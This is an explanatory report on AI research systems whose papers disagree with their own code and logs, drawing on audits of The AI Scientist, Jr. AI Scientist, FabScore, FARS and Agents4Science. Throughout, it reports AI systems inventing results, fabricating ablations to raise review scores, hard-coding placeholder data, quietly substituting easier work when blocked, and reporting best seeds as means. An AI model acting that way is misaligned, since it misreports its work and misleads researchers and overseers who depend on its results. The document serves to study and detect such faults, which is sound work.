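# Mismatch between described methods, executed code and reported numbers in AI-written papers

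## How an automated system turns experiments into a paper, and where the two can disagree

An automated research system uses language models to propose an idea, write and run code to test it, and write a paper about the outcome. The best-known systems work on machine learning, where experiments are programs and need no laboratory. The company Sakana AI and university partners built an early one, The AI Scientist. Lu, Lu and colleagues put its cost at under $15 a paper in *The AI Scientist* (2024). *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version produced a manuscript that reviewers scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

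Readers of such a paper usually have only its text. The record is everything the run leaves behind: code, configuration, execution logs and result files. A mismatch is any disagreement between the paper's text and the record. It can be as small as a wrong count of training rounds or as large as a reported experiment that never took place.

### From idea to manuscript

*A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) divides the work into six stages, from literature review to finished paper. For tracing a single number, it is more useful to divide the work into idea, code, execution, result files, summary and manuscript.

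The 2024 AI Scientist shows the basic sequence. It starts with an idea and a plan of experiments, and a coding assistant edits a program to carry out the plan. If the program fails or runs out of time, the assistant uses the error message to repair the code and tries again, up to four times. After each completed experiment, it receives the results, writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal and plans the next one. It then makes the plots and adds a note on what each contains. Lu and colleagues meant these notes and figures to hold everything the paper would need. The writing stage uses them to fill in a blank conference template section by section. It is instructed to use only real results, to reduce hallucination, which is text that a language model generates with no basis in the material it was given.

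Newer systems run many experiments side by side. For the second version of The AI Scientist, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) replaced the single line of experiments with a tree. Each node is one version of an experiment, with its script, measurements and any error message. The system labels a node "buggy" if its code crashes, and may try to repair it later. Some nodes repeat their parent experiment with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, to show how much the results vary. Other nodes run no new experiments and only write a script that combines the repeats into a mean and a standard deviation. The record can therefore hold many accuracy figures for nearly the same experiment. Some come from abandoned versions, some from single seeds, and some from ablations, which are runs with one component removed to see how much it mattered. Only a handful of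 these figures belong in the paper, and each must be matched with the right description.

The writing stage often has to select what to report without access to the full experimental record. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage in several systems. In the second AI Scientist, the writing model receives summaries from all four stages of the search, including the ablations, although the final code comes from a single node. In AutoResearchClaw, a 23-stage pipeline, coding and writing are disconnected phases, and the writing model receives metadata about the experiments but not the program's logic. The paper's own system, also called ScientistOne, gives its writer the experimental log, the scores and the code, and ties each factual claim in the outline to a specific log line, score, citation or ablation result.

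If a summary keeps "best accuracy 84.2" but drops the number of completed runs, the writing model cannot recover that number. The resulting error can be hard to spot from the text because the abstract, results and discussion all draw on the same faulty summary and therefore agree with one another. A description that once matched the code can also stop matching it, because these systems often generate and revise the document, code and experiments independently, as Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Text*.

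### The kinds of mismatch

A numerical claim is a number that a paper reports as a result, as opposed to a setting such as a learning rate. If the record does not support it, it is an unsupported number. An unsupported number is either absent, meaning it appears nowhere in the record, or wrong-source, meaning it appears there but belongs to another experiment, metric or run (also called misattribution). Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Beyond fabrication* with the labels "not found" and "wrong source". Their second label includes using the wrong statistic, such as a standard deviation where the paper reports a mean. They caution that a number missing from the record is not necessarily invented, because the system may have computed it without saving it.

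In a method-code mismatch, the paper describes a procedure that differs from the one the code implements. *Dude* (2026), which presents a tool for finding such differences, looks for them in six places:

- the steps of the algorithm
- the model
- the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to minimise
- the evaluation
- the data
- the training settings

Shen and colleagues distinguish three ways the code can differ from the described method: a component is missing, it runs but follows substantially different steps, or it is defined and never used. A reader who only searches the code for the component's name will miss the third kind. Meng and colleagues count only a fundamentally different algorithm as a mismatch and accept the omission of implementation details as ordinary simplification. Under a stricter rule, the same papers would have more mismatches.

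Unperformed work is an experiment or analysis that the paper reports but that never ran or never finished. Placeholder data are synthetic or hard-coded values used in place of real data or a real measurement, such as when a script draws random numbers around 0.85 and saves them as success rates. The number in the paper can then match both the result file and the program's output, and a second run with the same fixed seed will reproduce it. Someone has to read the code to discover that nothing was measured.

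These kinds overlap. A paper that names a public dataset while its code generates synthetic examples has both placeholder data and a method-code mismatch. A study that allows only one label per claim therefore needs a rule for which label takes priority.

Invented citations and overclaiming also occur in AI-written papers, but they are separate problems from mismatches between methods, code and numbers. An invented citation refers to a work that does not exist. Finding one requires searching a scholarly database, because the run's own files don't show whether a cited work exists. *FARS* (2026), a report on an automated research system deployed at scale, lists nonexistent references separately from untraceable numbers and disagreements between paper and code. Overclaiming means drawing too strong a conclusion from sound data. For example, a paper may correctly report every score, each traceable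 to the right run, and then call its method "near-optimal" based on one benchmark.

### A made-up example

In an invented example, a paper contains the sentence "Our method reaches a mean accuracy of 84.2% over five seeds." The configuration file specifies five seeds. According to the log, three runs finished, with accuracies of 84.2%, 80.8% and 80.1%, and two crashed. The mean of the three finished runs is 81.7%.

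The sentence contains two mismatches. The figure 84.2 is a wrong-source number, because the paper presents the best single seed's result as a mean. The phrase "over five seeds" describes unperformed work, because two of the five runs crashed. An accurate sentence would give a mean of 81.7 over three completed seeds and mention the two crashes.

The log contains 84.2, so it is not an absent number. Searching the log for a reported number is a weak check because it would miss the problem here. These facts don't establish a method-code mismatch either, since the code was set up to run five seeds and two of the runs crashed. If the script that combined the runs had taken the maximum and labelled it "mean", the paper would also have a method-code mismatch. If the system had filled in scores for the two crashed runs, those scores would be placeholder data. If the paper had added a standard deviation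 of 0.4 that appears in no file, that would be an absent number.

The 2.5-point gap could easily matter in a comparison. If a competing method scored 83.0, the reported figure would beat it, but the recorded mean would fall below it. Both errors have also occurred in practice. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a paper that reported a single seed's result as the average over seeds, and a paper that claimed ten seeds when nine had run.

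### What "fabrication" means

Studies differ on whether the made-up sentence counts as "fabrication". In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the word to any discrepancy between the described method and the code, or between the reported results and those the code produces, and sort the cases into data, experiment and result fabrication. Their definition covers the made-up sentence, and also a discrepancy caused by an unintentional bug. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reserve the word for a number that no run produced, so by their definition 84.2 is misattributed rather than fabricated.

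Shen and colleagues use the word even more narrowly, in the names of particular faults. Their "fabricated datasets" include cases where a paper names a dataset but the code uses only a minor part of it, and they count such faults whether or not the system introduced them intentionally. None of these definitions requires intent, although Alfaqeeh and colleagues call fabrication a question of intent when discussing remedies. Rates of "fabrication" from different studies therefore can't be compared without knowing what each study counted.

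### Four explanations and what they predict

The same false sentence can come about in quite different ways, and the remedy depends on which. Four explanations are worth keeping apart.

The model may invent text. Machine learning papers usually report a mean over several seeds, and a language model can write a plausible mean whether or not it has the actual figure. If 84.2 was invented, its match with the best seed would be a coincidence, but the model could well have invented "five seeds", a stock phrase that nobody checked against the log.

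A system may lose or mix results when it passes them from one stage to the next. This is one form of pipeline fault, an error in how a system's stages run or pass on information. For example, if the summary gives the planned number of seeds and the best score but leaves out the crashes and the mean, a writing model that relies on it will produce something very close to the false sentence.

A bug may make the experiment's code do something other than intended, such as taking the maximum where the plan called for an average. The result file then contains wrong numbers, which the paper repeats.

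The system may also substitute something easier to finish a blocked task. For example, the instructions might call for a result over five seeds, but two runs crash and repeated repairs fail. The system then uses only the results it has, or generates the missing ones, and the paper does not mention the change.

Four tests help to tell these apart. The last of them relies on the trace, the step-by-step transcript of the model's messages and actions.

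| Explanation | Is the number elsewhere in the record? | Does the error recur in the same form? | Does it disappear when the writer is given the record? | Does the trace show awareness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented text | Usually not, apart from chance matches | Rarely; details change from draft to draft | Mostly, if the right figure exists | Unlikely |
| Hand-off fault | Often, under a different description | Yes, wherever results pass through the same faulty step | Yes, if the record is complete and well labelled | No |
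| Bug in the code | Yes, where the paper would lead one to look | Yes, whenever the same code runs | Not from result files alone; the code may reveal it | No |
| Substitution | Often, as the output of the substitute | When the same obstacle returns, though the substitute may vary | Not reliably; the writer may disclose the substitution | Often, as a failed attempt followed by a workaround |

None of these tests is conclusive alone. Short numbers can match by accident. For example, 84.2 might also appear in a log as a running time in seconds. Recurrence is stronger evidence that a detail was not invented, because invented details seldom repeat exactly. Meng and colleagues describe a related case with citations, in which a false reference that looked like a hallucination appeared in identical form in three papers. It came from a hand-edited list of standard works shipped with the system, which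 gave the wrong title for a real paper.

Giving the writing model the record separates writing errors from experiment errors. It does less to separate invention from a bad hand-off, because access to the record should reduce both. Often both contribute to the same error. For example, the summary omits a standard deviation, the template has a place for one, and the model fills it with an invented value. An auditor therefore needs to know exactly what input the writing model received. If the summary contained the correct mean of 81.7 and the paper still reports 84.2, the summary did not cause the error.

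Awareness is the hardest to establish. A transcript in which the model notes that the data are missing and then generates some is good evidence of substitution. The absence of such a remark proves little, because, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues note from earlier research, a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. They also cite a case that doesn't fit neatly into any of the four explanations. In InnovationEval, a 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, agents made many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no disclosure. Their transcripts show that they were aware of the practice. Nothing had blocked the task, and the numbers were real. A system could arrive at 84.2 in the same way, even with the correct mean available to it.

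## Checks by hand: papers read against their code and results

The most direct way to find a mismatch is to read the paper against the run's code and result files. The developers of the early systems checked some of their own papers this way, and a few outside researchers followed. A careful reader can identify the exact error and judge how much it matters to the paper's argument. A reader who knows the field can also spot implausibly good results, even when every file matches the text. The work is slow, and each of these checks covers only a handful of papers.

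### The first AI Scientist, as its developers saw it

When Lu and colleagues released The AI Scientist in August 2024, they examined in depth one of its papers, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", which the system had written with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. Their account is now mainly of historical interest, but it describes most of the kinds of error that later audits counted. The paper tests diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise, on small sets of two-dimensional points. Its proposed method splits the denoising network into a "global" and a "local" branch and learns how much weight to give each.

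Lu and colleagues compared the paper's main table with the experiment logs and found that every figure matched, correctly rounded to three decimal places. But the paper said the experiments had run on Nvidia V100 chips when they had run on H100s, and it named a version of the software library PyTorch that the system had never checked. The system had no way of knowing which chips it was running on, so it can't have copied the wrong entry from a log. That makes the hardware claim one of the clearest cases of invented text in these early checks.

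On one dataset, the new method had a slightly higher error than the old one (0.093 versus 0.090), but the paper called this a "3.3% improvement". Checking the two scores against the log would not expose the mistake, which is in the word "improvement".

The code also did less than the paper described. The local branch was supposed to work on an enlarged version of each point, and a layer did turn the two coordinates into four numbers. But the code passed on only the first two of the four, so the branch's input was no larger than the original. This method-code mismatch was caused by a bug that is easy to miss, since the layer exists, runs and has the right name.

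Lu and colleagues comment more briefly on nine other papers. In one, the system added a "style adapter" to a language model and trained it with style labels, but the paper does not explain where the labels come from. The code appears to assign them at random on every training step, so they would carry no information about style. The model still scored well, and Lu and colleagues suspect this was partly due to its extra parameters. Another paper contained a hallucinated plot.

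In rare cases, the system invented entire results. An early version of the writing prompt required it always to include confidence intervals and ablation studies. Because computing time was limited, the system had not always run the ablations, and it sometimes made up a whole table of their results. Lu and colleagues report that an instruction to use only real results resolved this. The problem therefore came partly from the model's tendency to invent and partly from a prompt that required results the system didn't have. They still advised readers to check the implementation by hand before trusting a result, and not to take the papers' scientific content at face value.

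*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a similar check by the developers on the second version's best-known product, the workshop paper that reviewers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. The workshop paper tested whether a neural network that reads sequences would generalise better to new arithmetic expressions if training penalised abrupt changes from one step to the next. Its wording could lead readers to think that the penalty applied to the network's hidden state, which is its running summary of what it has read. In the code, the penalty applied to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each symbol before the network processes it. The wording misled at least one reviewer, whose published review summarises the method as a penalty on changes in the hidden state.

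The training and test sets also overlapped by about 57%, so the network had already seen much of the test data. One figure caption misinterpreted the validation loss, and a plot showed one model clearly beating another, contrary to the text. Readers could have found the contradiction with the plot from the paper alone, but they would have needed the code to find the overlap. The reviewers' main concerns were the rationale for the method and the narrow range of experiments.

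Yamada and colleagues' 2026 *Nature* article on both versions still lists incorrect implementations of the main idea, errors in the experiments and many types of hallucination among the common failures. It gives no rate for any of them, though the audit of 144 papers in the next section gives one for the first version.

### An outside test with twelve experiments

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, installed the first AI Scientist and ran it on a task of their own. The system needs a template containing a working experiment to modify, a plotting script, a research goal and some starting ideas. Their template trained FunkSVD, a simple algorithm that predicts how users will rate items, on MovieLens-100k, a standard collection of film ratings. The goal was to make recommender systems use less energy. The template measured accuracy by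 root-mean-square error (RMSE), which reflects how far predicted ratings are from the real ones. The system used the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Beel and colleagues supplied two ideas and the system added ten, for a total of twelve proposed experiments.

Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix. It often cycled through flawed versions of the same code. It wrote manuscripts only for the seven experiments that ran, so the test does not show how it would have reported a failed one.

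Beel and colleagues found incorrect or hallucinated numerical results in four of the seven manuscripts. They describe discrepancies in both performance figures and hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Because it includes wrong settings as well as wrong results, this count is looser than a count of papers with unsupported numbers. They also do not separate numbers missing from the experiment's output from numbers taken from the wrong place, so the count does not show how many of the errors the model invented.

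Their most telling example concerns cross-validation, a way of testing a model by splitting the data into several parts, or folds, and testing on each in turn. The usual method, k-fold, fixes the number of folds in advance. Beel and Baumgart had worked on a variant called e-fold, which adjusts the number to save energy, and the team gave it to the system as a starting idea. The system's plan was to test e at 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2 throughout and did not re-run the k-fold baseline. The results made e-fold look better than k-fold. Beel and colleagues call this impossible, because e-fold can save energy but can at best match k-fold's performance. A reader who didn't know this might have taken the result for a success.

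The coding assistant could revise each experiment in up to five rounds. In the e-fold run, its first edit added 818 characters, and the length of the code did not change in the next four rounds, so they evidently did not correct the fault. Beel and colleagues do not report how the manuscript described the values of e. If the manuscript said that the experiment had covered all four, it had a method-code mismatch and also reported work that was not done.

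Another manuscript described an algorithm as energy-efficient because RMSE had improved and training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had increased. The one-second difference could easily be chance, and the manuscript discussed neither that possibility nor the extra memory. The numbers may well be right, so on the evidence given this is overclaiming rather than a mismatch.

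The AI Scientist's reviewing module recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts. Its reasons included the single small dataset and weak theoretical justification, both fair points, but it missed the flawed experimental results. The module works only from text extracted from the PDF, so it could not check the results against the code or logs.

### Experiments that Jr. AI Scientist never ran

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a University of Tokyo system that had a newer model and far more material to work with. The system receives a published paper with its source text and code, looks for a weakness, modifies the method until it beats the original, and writes a paper about the improvement. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does most of the programming and writing, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the model for the code.

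Miyai and colleagues started from three published papers, two of them their own. Those two are about out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs that belong to none of the categories a model was trained on. The third is about detecting whether a given text was part of a language model's training data. The team then compared one generated manuscript for each starting paper with its code and results.

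Miyai and colleagues found no citations of non-existent works and no invalid methods, such as ones that leak test data, but they did find descriptions of auxiliary experiments that were never run. They point to passages in both of the papers on out-of-distribution detection. The writing agent had explicit instructions not to include non-existent results. Lu and colleagues had reported the same kind of instruction as a solution a year earlier, but it evidently doesn't work in every system. The invented experiments tended to appear in ablations and supporting analyses rather than the main results, and Miyai and colleagues warn that even human reviewers could overlook them.

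The system's development helps to explain why they turn up in those places. Before a paper is final, the system revises it in response to comments from an AI reviewer. When a comment asked for more thorough ablation studies, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score improved. As with the invented table in the first AI Scientist, the request was for a standard part of a paper that was missing from the record. Miyai and colleagues then prohibited fabrication more firmly and organised the summaries of results better, which reduced the problem but did not end it.

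The paper on detecting training data has a method-code mismatch that runs from its title into its formulas. The original method gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score and averages the lowest scores. The generated paper, subtitled "A Multi-Scale Weighted Residual Approach", replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which each token's weight is the product of three factors:

weight = residual factor × position factor × multi-scale factor

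The multi-scale factor is meant to favour tokens whose scores stand out from those around them. The paper computes the local trend in the scores with three degrees of smoothing, and it lists the settings for each. For each trend it calculates 1 + 0.3 × (the token's distance from the trend ÷ the standard deviation of those distances), then multiplies the three values. A token two standard deviations from all three trends would get a factor of 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6, or about 4.1.

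The multi-scale analysis did not affect the reported scores. Miyai and colleagues noted in the margin of the manuscript that the code includes it only as an option, which the experiment did not use. In effect the factor was 1 for every token, and the scores came from a simpler method than the one in the title. Miyai and colleagues trace such errors to the improvement stage, in which the coding agent makes so many changes that the code becomes hard to describe accurately.

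The same manuscript describes the changes in a chart as "dramatic", although the difference is hard to see, according to another marginal note. The system's prompts may have contributed, since they instruct the model that gives feedback on drafts not to flag overstated claims but to suggest ways to make them more compelling with the existing evidence.

Expert knowledge mattered most for an error that Miyai and colleagues met repeatedly during development. In the usual test code for out-of-distribution detection, each batch contains either only images from familiar categories or only images from unfamiliar ones. The coding agent often added a step that normalised the results within each batch. Because the batch's statistics depended on which kind of image it held, this step could raise the measured performance without improving the detector. A paper that reported such a score could match its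 code and result files in every detail, so comparing the three would not expose the error, but a specialist would recognise that the step is invalid.

Higher review scores did not guarantee fewer errors. The system produced 18 papers, six for each starting paper, and Miyai and colleagues scored them all with DeepReviewer, a language model trained to review papers. For the starting paper LoCoOp, they selected a manuscript that scored 6 out of 10, although others had scored 6.25 and 6.50. They found more hallucinated numbers and claims in the higher-scoring manuscripts. This fits with the invented ablations that raised a review score, but it is weak evidence for a general link. The comparison covers only a few drafts from one project, and they give no counts of the hallucinations. They had also picked the lower-scoring manuscript after inspecting its content, results and code, so it was likely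 to have fewer errors than the others.

### Why these counts are not rates

Most of the papers in these checks had already been selected from a larger set. For the workshop, the developers of The AI Scientist chose three ideas from a larger pool, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript for each. Yamada and colleagues state that one criterion was whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors. That criterion removes many of the papers likely to contain a method-code mismatch. Miyai and colleagues kept three of 18 papers, so the invented experiments they describe were in manuscripts chosen as the best. In both cases the unselected output was probably worse.

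Beel and colleagues avoided this problem by reading every manuscript their run produced, but there were only seven. All seven came from one template, one dataset and one model, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, four out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 18% and 90%. The checking was also modest in scale, since Beel and colleagues spent about ten hours in total thinking up the starting ideas, reviewing the outputs and refining the results.

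Who did the checking also matters. Developers are well placed to find errors because they have every log and know where their system is weak. But they also choose which cases to publish and have an interest in making the system look good. Admitting errors goes against that interest, so the errors they report are credible, but a short list of them is poor evidence that there were few.

The models are also old. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 date from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and later models write and debug code far better. The following sections cover larger audits, including some of systems built on 2026 models.

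## Checks by a coding agent that reads and runs the code of 144 papers

A coding agent can read code far faster than a person, so it can check more papers than anyone has checked by hand. For FabScore, Chen and colleagues gave one 144 AI-written papers with their code. The agent checked 6,978 claims one by one and ran the code when reading it was not enough. Their abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, gives the same headline figures as their preprint.

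### From a paper to a verdict

FabScore first extracts claims. Each value in a results table and each figure counts as one claim. The agent then adds numerical results from the text of the results section, unless a table already contains them. It skips settings such as the batch size and statements without a number, such as "our method performs better".

The agent next does a static analysis, reading the paper, the code and any saved output without running anything. This settles some claims. For example, a log that records the reported score supports the claim, and a script that trains a different model from the one named in the paper contradicts the paper. To check a figure, the agent has to find or regenerate the data behind it, because a finished image in the repository could be left over from an earlier experiment.

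The agent then takes the claims that need more evidence one at a time. It reuses earlier output where it clearly fits, and otherwise runs the smallest command that would test the claim. If an intermediate file is missing, the agent must first try to produce it with the paper's own scripts. Chen and colleagues ran all this on a server with a single graphics processor, so the agent could not run some long experiments.

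Each claim ends up with one of six verdicts:

- **Verified:** the code, its saved output or a new run supports the claim.
- **Data fabrication:** the code uses different input data from those in the paper.
- **Experiment fabrication:** the code carries out a different procedure from the one in the paper.
- **Result fabrication:** data and procedure match, but the reported value differs from what the code produces.
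- **No code files:** the repository contains nothing relevant to the claim.
- **Insufficient evidence:** it contains something relevant, but too little to decide.

Chen and colleagues group the last two as "unverifiable". "Contradicted" is a more neutral word for claims given one of the three fabrication verdicts.

When a claim has several faults, the agent gives only the verdict for the earliest one in the workflow, so data fabrication takes priority over experiment fabrication, which takes priority over result fabrication. In the invented example from the first section, a paper presented its best seed's accuracy of 84.2% as a mean. If the script calculated the mean correctly, the verdict would be result fabrication. If the script took the maximum and labelled it "mean", the verdict would be experiment fabrication. If the script also used synthetic data in place of a named dataset, the verdict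 would be data fabrication, and the statistics would not include the false mean.

Two of the rules affect how to read the rates. First, the agent needs a visible conflict to call something fabrication, so missing code alone is never enough. If a paper reports an ablation that left no trace in the repository, the agent marks it as unverifiable, even if nobody ever ran the ablation. Second, one fault can count many times. If an evaluation script outputs made-up scores, every number in the resulting table is a separate contradicted claim.

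### What the human check measured

Chen and colleagues tested FabScore on 30 randomly selected papers with two different coding agents. Six people with experience in AI research examined the claims that FabScore had marked as fabrications. Two of them judged each claim independently and then agreed on a verdict.

| | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims marked as fabrications | 144 | 337 |
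| Confirmed by the experts | 142 (98.6%) | 270 (80.1%) |
| Confirmed, with the right type of fabrication | 119 | 249 |

Codex's most common mistake, made 54 times, was to report experiment fabrication where the experts thought the evidence was insufficient. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full audit because it raised few false alarms.

The 98.6% is FabScore's precision, the share of its detections that were correct. Chen and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of all real faults that FabScore detected, because they considered it too much work to find every fault in the 30 papers. The experts looked only at claims that FabScore had flagged, so they never saw any that the agent had wrongly marked as verified.

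The comparison between the two agents suggests that Claude Code missed many discrepancies. On the same 30 papers, the experts confirmed 128 more detections from Codex than from Claude Code. Even if Codex found everything that Claude Code found, Claude Code's recall was at most 142 out of 270, or 53%. This calculation is rough because the agents may have divided the papers into claims differently. The result is consistent with *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), where the best models found fewer than half of the known discrepancies between real papers and their code. FabScore's rates are therefore better read as lower bounds.

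The precision figure is a little less reliable because the experts saw FabScore's verdict and explanation next to each claim, which may have made them more inclined to agree. Claims from the same paper also often share a fault, so 144 detections in 30 papers amount to far fewer than 144 independent tests.

Claude Code was less reliable at identifying the type of fabrication. It gave the wrong type in 23 confirmed detections, and in 18 of these it labeled as result fabrication what the experts labeled as experiment fabrication. In those 18 cases, it had found that a number disagreed with a log but had not looked further into the code. The full audit probably undercounts method-code mismatches for the same reason.

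### Half the claims verified, a fifth contradicted

Across all 144 papers, FabScore verified 50.0% of the claims, could not verify 28.8% and contradicted 21.2%. The contradicted claims consist of experiment fabrication (16.8% of all claims), result fabrication (3.0%) and data fabrication (1.4%). Nearly four in five contradicted claims thus involve a mismatch between the described method and the code.

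| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Contradicted | Papers with a contradicted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
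| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The overall rate of contradicted claims, 21.2%, depends heavily on the mix of papers. The 27 rejected Agents4Science papers contain a fifth of the claims but half of the contradicted ones. With fewer of these papers, the rate would have been much lower, so it is not an estimate for AI-written papers in general.

Agents4Science was an online conference held in October 2025. AI systems had to be the main authors and also wrote most of the reviews. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48. People could be co-authors, and many contributed a good deal. Authors reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in only 23.3% of submissions. People may therefore have caused some of the mismatches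 in these papers.

FabScore covers all 27 accepted papers that came with code. It contradicted 11.7% of their claims, a lower rate than for The AI Scientist's papers, but could not verify 68.5%. Among the claims it could either verify or contradict, it contradicted 37% in the accepted papers, 64% in the rejected ones and 14% in The AI Scientist's. The accepted papers contain about 90 claims each, compared with 18 for MLR-Agent's, so they have more chances to include at least one contradicted claim. The conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 13.8% of the 1,027 claims that FabScore flagged across the accepted and rejected papers.

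MLR-Agent comes from MLR-Bench, an earlier study by some of the same researchers that also found many invalid results. FabScore contradicted about 270 claims in 15 of MLR-Agent's 30 papers and none in the other 15. That is about 18 contradicted claims per affected paper, which matches the average number of claims in an MLR-Agent paper. Most of the results in the affected papers therefore seem to have failed together, as they would if the whole experiment relied on made-up data or a simulated component.

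The sources differ in their models, starting materials and tasks, so it is hard to say why their rates differ. The AI Scientist ran on 2024 models, but people gave it working code and fixed datasets to start from. Chen and colleagues think this explains why FabScore found no data fabrication in its papers. MLR-Agent used newer models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but had to write its code from scratch for open-ended research tasks. Agents4Science papers came from many models and teams. Comparing MLR-Agent with The AI Scientist therefore does not show that newer models make more errors, and the low rate for FARS does not show that they have solved the problem.

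### Why FARS scored so well

FARS, a system from the company Analemma, wrote 166 papers in one continuous run in 2026. In FabScore's sample of these papers, only about five of the 1,352 claims were contradicted, all of them result fabrications. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models and a more elaborate division of work between agents may explain the low number.

The system's design offers a more specific reason. According to *FARS*, the experiment stage saves results in a fixed place, and another agent links each central claim to the experiments and files that support it before drafting begins. The writing stage then checks numbers against those source files, much as FabScore does when it compares a table with the logs.

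Human reviewers recorded integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers (27.9%), compared with three of 30 in FabScore's sample. Analemma recruited these volunteers, who had reviewing experience, and gave them the code, logs and raw output for each paper. Their checklist was broader and included invented citations and flawed experimental designs, which explains part of the gap. But 20 of their 282 reviews formally flagged a paper and described a hallucinated method or baseline, a category that includes disagreements between paper and code. FabScore found no such disagreement in any of its 30 FARS papers. Some of the difference could be chance, since the samples differ and several reviews may concern the same paper. The agent may also have missed mismatches between method and code that people with the same files would have caught.

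### What was wrong with the contradicted claims

Chen and colleagues also sorted the 1,479 contradicted claims by reason. The table gives each reason's share within its own type of fabrication.

| Verdict | Reason | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data fabrication (99 claims) | Synthetic data in place of the real data described | 64.6% |
| | Non-existent or wrong dataset | 21.2% |
| | Values in the paper conflict with the data files | 14.1% |
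| Experiment fabrication (1,174 claims) | Simulated or hard-coded values replace part of the experiment | 44.6% |
| | A formula or metric gives wrong values | 24.0% |
| | The steps or their order differ from the description | 18.8% |
| | The code refers to an unavailable model or dataset | 3.8% |
| | A bug prevents correct execution | 3.5% |
| Result fabrication (206 claims) | Reported value conflicts with stored logs or files | 85.9% |
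| | Reported value conflicts with a new run | 10.2% |
| | Value is mathematically impossible | 2.9% |

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew up this list of reasons from FabScore's explanations and then chose one reason for each claim. It made each choice from the claim and the explanation, without seeing the code. Because the same model had also written the explanations, a misreading in the original audit would carry over into the table.

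Placeholder data, meaning synthetic datasets and simulated or hard-coded values, are the largest group, with about 590 claims, or 40% of all that FabScore contradicted. For example, submission 307 to Agents4Science reports, in a section on "real datasets", that its method for finding anomalies in changing networks improved on existing ones by 15–30% in F1, a standard score for detection accuracy. Four F1 scores are typed into the code and marked "Our Method", and according to a comment, the script creates synthetic data for demonstration. The repository contains no comparison of the methods on real data. Hard-coded scores would normally count as experiment fabrication, but because the data were also false, the priority rule makes this data fabrication.

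Submission 220 reports a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for a method called BiCA, and defines success rate as the share of episodes that reach the goal within a limited number of steps. The evaluation script uses a placeholder instead of counting episodes. It sets a base rate of 0.85 and draws random values from a normal distribution. These draws can produce a spread like the ± 4.5, which looks like variation between trials.

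FARS task FA0291 is the opposite case, in which the paper departs from a recorded result. One of its tables gives a difference of about 10 percentage points in the true positive rate, the share of positive cases that a detector catches. The results file records 2.2 points for that configuration, and the agent found no file that supported a value near 10 for any variant. This is an absent number, in the terms of the first section, and it shows that FARS's check of numbers against source files can fail.

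Chen and colleagues conclude that systems take shortcuts when an idea is too complex for them to implement. That fits the hard-coded values well but the wrong formulas less well, since these may be plain mistakes. It also doesn't explain why a paper would report 10 when the file contains 2.2. FabScore examines only what a run left behind. The comment in submission 307 shows that whoever wrote the script knew the data were synthetic, but the files don't show whether an attempt to use real data had failed first or whether the script began as a demonstration that nobody replaced.

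Most of the contradicted claims in the table were already wrong in the code or its input, before the system wrote any text. About 12% conflict with stored logs or files, the kind of error most likely to arise during writing. However, more than two-thirds of the contradicted claims come from Agents4Science, so this split may not hold for fully automated systems.

### The audits that Agents4Science published

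Agents4Science also had a coding agent, Claude Code, audit its submissions. Claude Code gave each submission an overall risk rating instead of a verdict on each claim. The Agents4Science *Paper Submissions* page lists the audit result for each submission, with the full report where one is available. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, by the team behind an accepted paper, mentions a code audit among the checks that the paper passed.

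Some of the reports describe severe mismatches. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 295 covers a paper on new catalysts that claims to have tested candidate alloys with density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method for calculating material properties. The auditor, which rated the submission critical, found that the code drew the energies at random, under a comment that called them mock results for demonstration.

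The paper also states that 82% of the candidates were stable, meaning less than 0.05 electronvolts per atom above a reference energy. The function that estimates this difference returns a random number spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, so only about a quarter of candidates would pass, and the 82% evidently did not come from it. The submission also contained result files that none of its scripts could have produced, and the auditor concluded that the results had come from somewhere else. It is impossible to tell from the files whether that was a real calculation.

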